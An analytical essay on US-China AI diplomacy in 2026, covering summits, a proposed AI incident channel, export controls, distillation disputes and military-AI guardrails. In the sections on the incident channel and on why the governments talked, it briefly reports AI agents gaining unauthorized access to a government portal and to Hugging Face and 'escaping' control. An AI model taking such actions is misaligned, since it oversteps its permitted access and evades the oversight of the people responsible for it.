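| Shenzhen, 19 November | Tighter limits on advanced chips and rented computing power | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

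### Controls at home and accusations abroad

Shortly before the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a memo that Chinese organizations were stealing American developers' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of reactions to the summit, were unsure how promising the new channels were.

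*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials favoured the talks because they expected Washington to gain valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government trying to win the race could therefore want such talks as much as one hoping to end it.

In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing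 System* (2026) argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

The withdrawal kept Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days, going well beyond Biden's 2023 order, which only required developers to report what they were doing. It delayed the use of finished models but not the training of new ones, and there is no sign that it depended on anything China did. Governments use export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, so rivalry may have motivated the measure as much as fear of an accident did.

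At talks in July, the two governments disagreed about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

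An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American developers who speed up also speed up their Chinese rivals, and guarding their models would protect their lead better than moving faster.

### The September agreement

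On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that they had focused on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

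Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On the last day of the visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the leaders had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included one, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents.

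| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name each side uses for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government did not use the term in its text. Two days later, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

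Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including existing chatbots, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans. The difference is harmless in the name of a meeting but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a ban on developing superintelligence would, in Trump's sense of the word, be a ban on developing any AI.

### What the channel requires

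Neither text requires anyone to report anything. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

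In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Because the developer was American and the victim Australian, the agreement leaves open whether Washington should tell Beijing about such a case. China might want to know because a similar agent could enter its systems. American officials might prefer not to reveal what the most capable American models can do or how they escaped.

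The Chinese negotiators apparently knew that the agreement was unfinished. One person involved told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The account listed what they still had to settle:

- which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviour as a serious loss of control;
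- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- what happens to a side that fails to report.

These parts would oblige the two countries to use the channel, rather than just give them a number to call. Even with all of them, the channel would deal only with accidents that had already happened. The September texts did not limit how fast either country could train or release new models, and did not provide for inspections.

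The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Guo wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

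### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they would keep competing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction.

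The promise to exchange testing methods was the most useful part of the speech, because each side gains if the other catches a dangerous model in time. But that same month The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. American officials would therefore have to share with China what they were withholding from the American public, or keep the exchange very general.

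Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging on the day of Bessent's speech. Asked whether the two governments had seriously discussed AI guardrails since the September summit, he said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

The rivalry also intensified in the week of the next summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The same day a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive blocs in AI (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

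Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were warm in public, although disputes over chips remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

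Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first rule would forbid an air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself, but the second might allow it.

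Either rule would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary in 2024 echoed the American wording, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader understanding but does not list the guardrails. Until China confirms the military agreement, it is best to treat it as an American account of what the two sides discussed.

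#### The missing November exchange

The dialogue may not have taken place in November. On 8 October Mao would not say when it would be held or whether senior officials would attend. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still described the dialogue as set for that month. As of 5 December, neither government is known to have announced a meeting or a result.

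Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned as the promised exchange. Those conversations would satisfy the White House's wording, "by November", but would fit the Chinese wording less easily if they took place in October. Neither government had yet publicly answered the questions left over from September about what to report and how fast.

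### How officials changed their language

On 14 September, six days before the New York talks, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He also called them a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win the race. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders and state-backed media were dismissing Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" that would help the United States.

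Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026).

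In two months Trump had gone from denying the danger to accepting that somebody had to manage it. But he would accept guardrails only if he could be sure of not falling behind in the race. Rules that bound China equally would seem to meet that condition, yet EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he also opposed global regulation. He may doubt that China would obey such rules, in which case he would want better verification. Or he may want to keep a lead, in which case he would not want an agreement between equals at all.

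Chinese officials went further in describing the danger. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

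China has a motive to stress the danger, because a general slowdown would hurt the country in the lead most. That motive explains speeches to foreign audiences better than it explains an essay in a journal for Party members. The essay is therefore somewhat better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, or at least of what they are willing to let officials read. It does not commit the government to any limit on AI. New legislation might, but the announcement promised only that it would come sooner, and China also regulates AI to control information at home.

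### Agreements that neither power joined

Other countries tried to go further without the two leading powers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

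The promises were so weak that staying out of them is poor evidence that either government wanted to race. Some American companies promised to share alerts with one another and with foreign governments, even though their own government had not yet defined what counts as an alert. If those companies keep the promise, they may settle in practice some of the questions that Washington and Beijing left open.

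On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal was close to what China said it wanted and to what Kratsios had ruled out. China risks little by supporting a UN framework as long as it expects the United States to block one. Accepting independent oversight of its own developers would be much harder for China than speaking in favour of it, and an American offer to negotiate would test whether China would do so.

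### Why the two governments talked

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, so recent accidents did not start the talks. The accidents do help explain why the governments agreed on a channel for incidents in September, after officials had spent the summer reading about escaped agents. Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous agents among the threats the dialogue might discuss, along with cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups.

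Neither country would gain an advantage from a disaster of this kind, so fear of a shared loss is the most natural explanation for the agenda. It explains the timing less well, because Trump was calling that fear a hoax less than a week before his treasury secretary negotiated over it. He may have believed in smaller dangers, such as cyberattacks by criminals, without believing that AI could destroy humanity.

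Trade bargaining explains more about how the talks took place. Trade negotiators conducted them as part of the trade consultations, and the AI agreement was one item in a package. In September the two governments also agreed to keep working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The White House said that China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The leaders also discussed Iran, North Korea and shipping. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Both governments therefore had reason to welcome an announcement that required them to give up nothing.

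But a wish for good headlines does not explain why they chose AI incidents. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might start with the easy subjects to build trust. There is also no public sign that either side traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs. If Washington had been using chips to secure Chinese cooperation, it probably would not have tightened the controls three days before the leaders met.

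American voters may have mattered too. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). The researcher Jacob Coxon had recently left Anthropic and publicly accused it and other AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and several heads of AI companies had called for stricter regulation. Trump's party was about to face elections, in which it lost control of Congress. Public worry could therefore explain his change of tone just as well as any change in his beliefs could. It does much less to explain China's part, since Xi does not face voters.

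Most likely, all of these causes contributed. The trade negotiations provided an occasion for an agreement, accidents gave it a subject, and public alarm made it more attractive to Trump. Both sides probably did fear a shared loss, but that fear didn't need to be strong, because the agreement required almost nothing of them.

Such an agreement is also weak evidence of which game the two governments think they are playing, because either game gives them a reason to sign one. A channel can build the trust that restraint needs in a stag hunt, but two countries that intend to race in a prisoner's dilemma also want to avoid an accident or a war. Bessent gave the second rationale when he said after Shenzhen that human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

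A good channel could even make racing more attractive. With a prize of 10 and a shared loss of 6, a country that races against a restrained rival gets −1, so it does better to show restraint and get 0. If early warnings cut the expected loss to 4, the same choice to race would bring +1, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. The channel would still help if the two countries are going to race anyway, because each would lose 4 on average instead of 6. Warnings could also make racing less attractive by showing each government how often AI systems go wrong, which would raise its estimate of the loss. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without reports nobody can build up the record of cases needed to understand how the risks develop.

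### Whether either side slowed down

The US government did slow one American company by withdrawing Anthropic's models in June. The government's framework may also delay other releases by up to 30 days if developers wait for officials to finish testing. A government that cared only about speed would not impose these measures. But they came before the agreement with China and were not part of it. They also applied to releases, so developers could keep training new models.

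Otherwise the United States tried to slow China. The November chip rules lengthen the American lead if they work. Bessent, who did not propose using the extra time for precautions, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is the reasoning behind the saviour premium, in which a country races because it trusts itself with the technology more than it trusts its rival. Fear of losing the race may not be the only reason for the new rules, which followed spying allegations that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

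There is no sign that the Chinese government slowed anything for the sake of safety. Chinese companies ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, but Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, China accepted slower progress for now in return for independence from American suppliers. That would be preparation for a longer rivalry rather than restraint.

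The restraint in 2026 thus came from companies acting alone and from one government restricting its own developers. Neither state gave something up in return for the other doing so.

### The channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so both governments knew from experience what it was for and who would use it. The United States and China had not been through an AI crisis together. The accidents of 2026 happened to companies, and none led to a confrontation between the two governments.

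It helps to set up a channel before a crisis, and Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking by the time one comes. But the lack of a crisis also made it easier to leave the details for later. The hotline had a narrow purpose and a machine in each capital, while the United States and China so far only intend to set up an AI channel.

The AI channel and the 1963 nuclear hotline also differ in who learns of the danger first. Governments controlled the nuclear weapons of 1963, so a leader could find out what his own forces were doing and tell the other side. The first people to notice that an AI system has escaped will usually work for a company, which may not discover the escape at once and may be embarrassed to report it. For the channel to work, both countries would need to require developers to report incidents quickly. In September, Trump and Xi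 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which is closer to the original hotline in this respect.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the hotline agreement within two months. Negotiators had been working on a test ban for years, and each side could check the other's compliance from a distance, so the hotline did not cause the treaty. In 2026 Washington and Beijing had no comparable draft to return to and no agreed way to check how the other was training its models. Ten weeks after they announced the channel, they had agreed on no limits to AI development, and the United States had tightened its chip controls.

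Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires less than a month later, so they will again have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.
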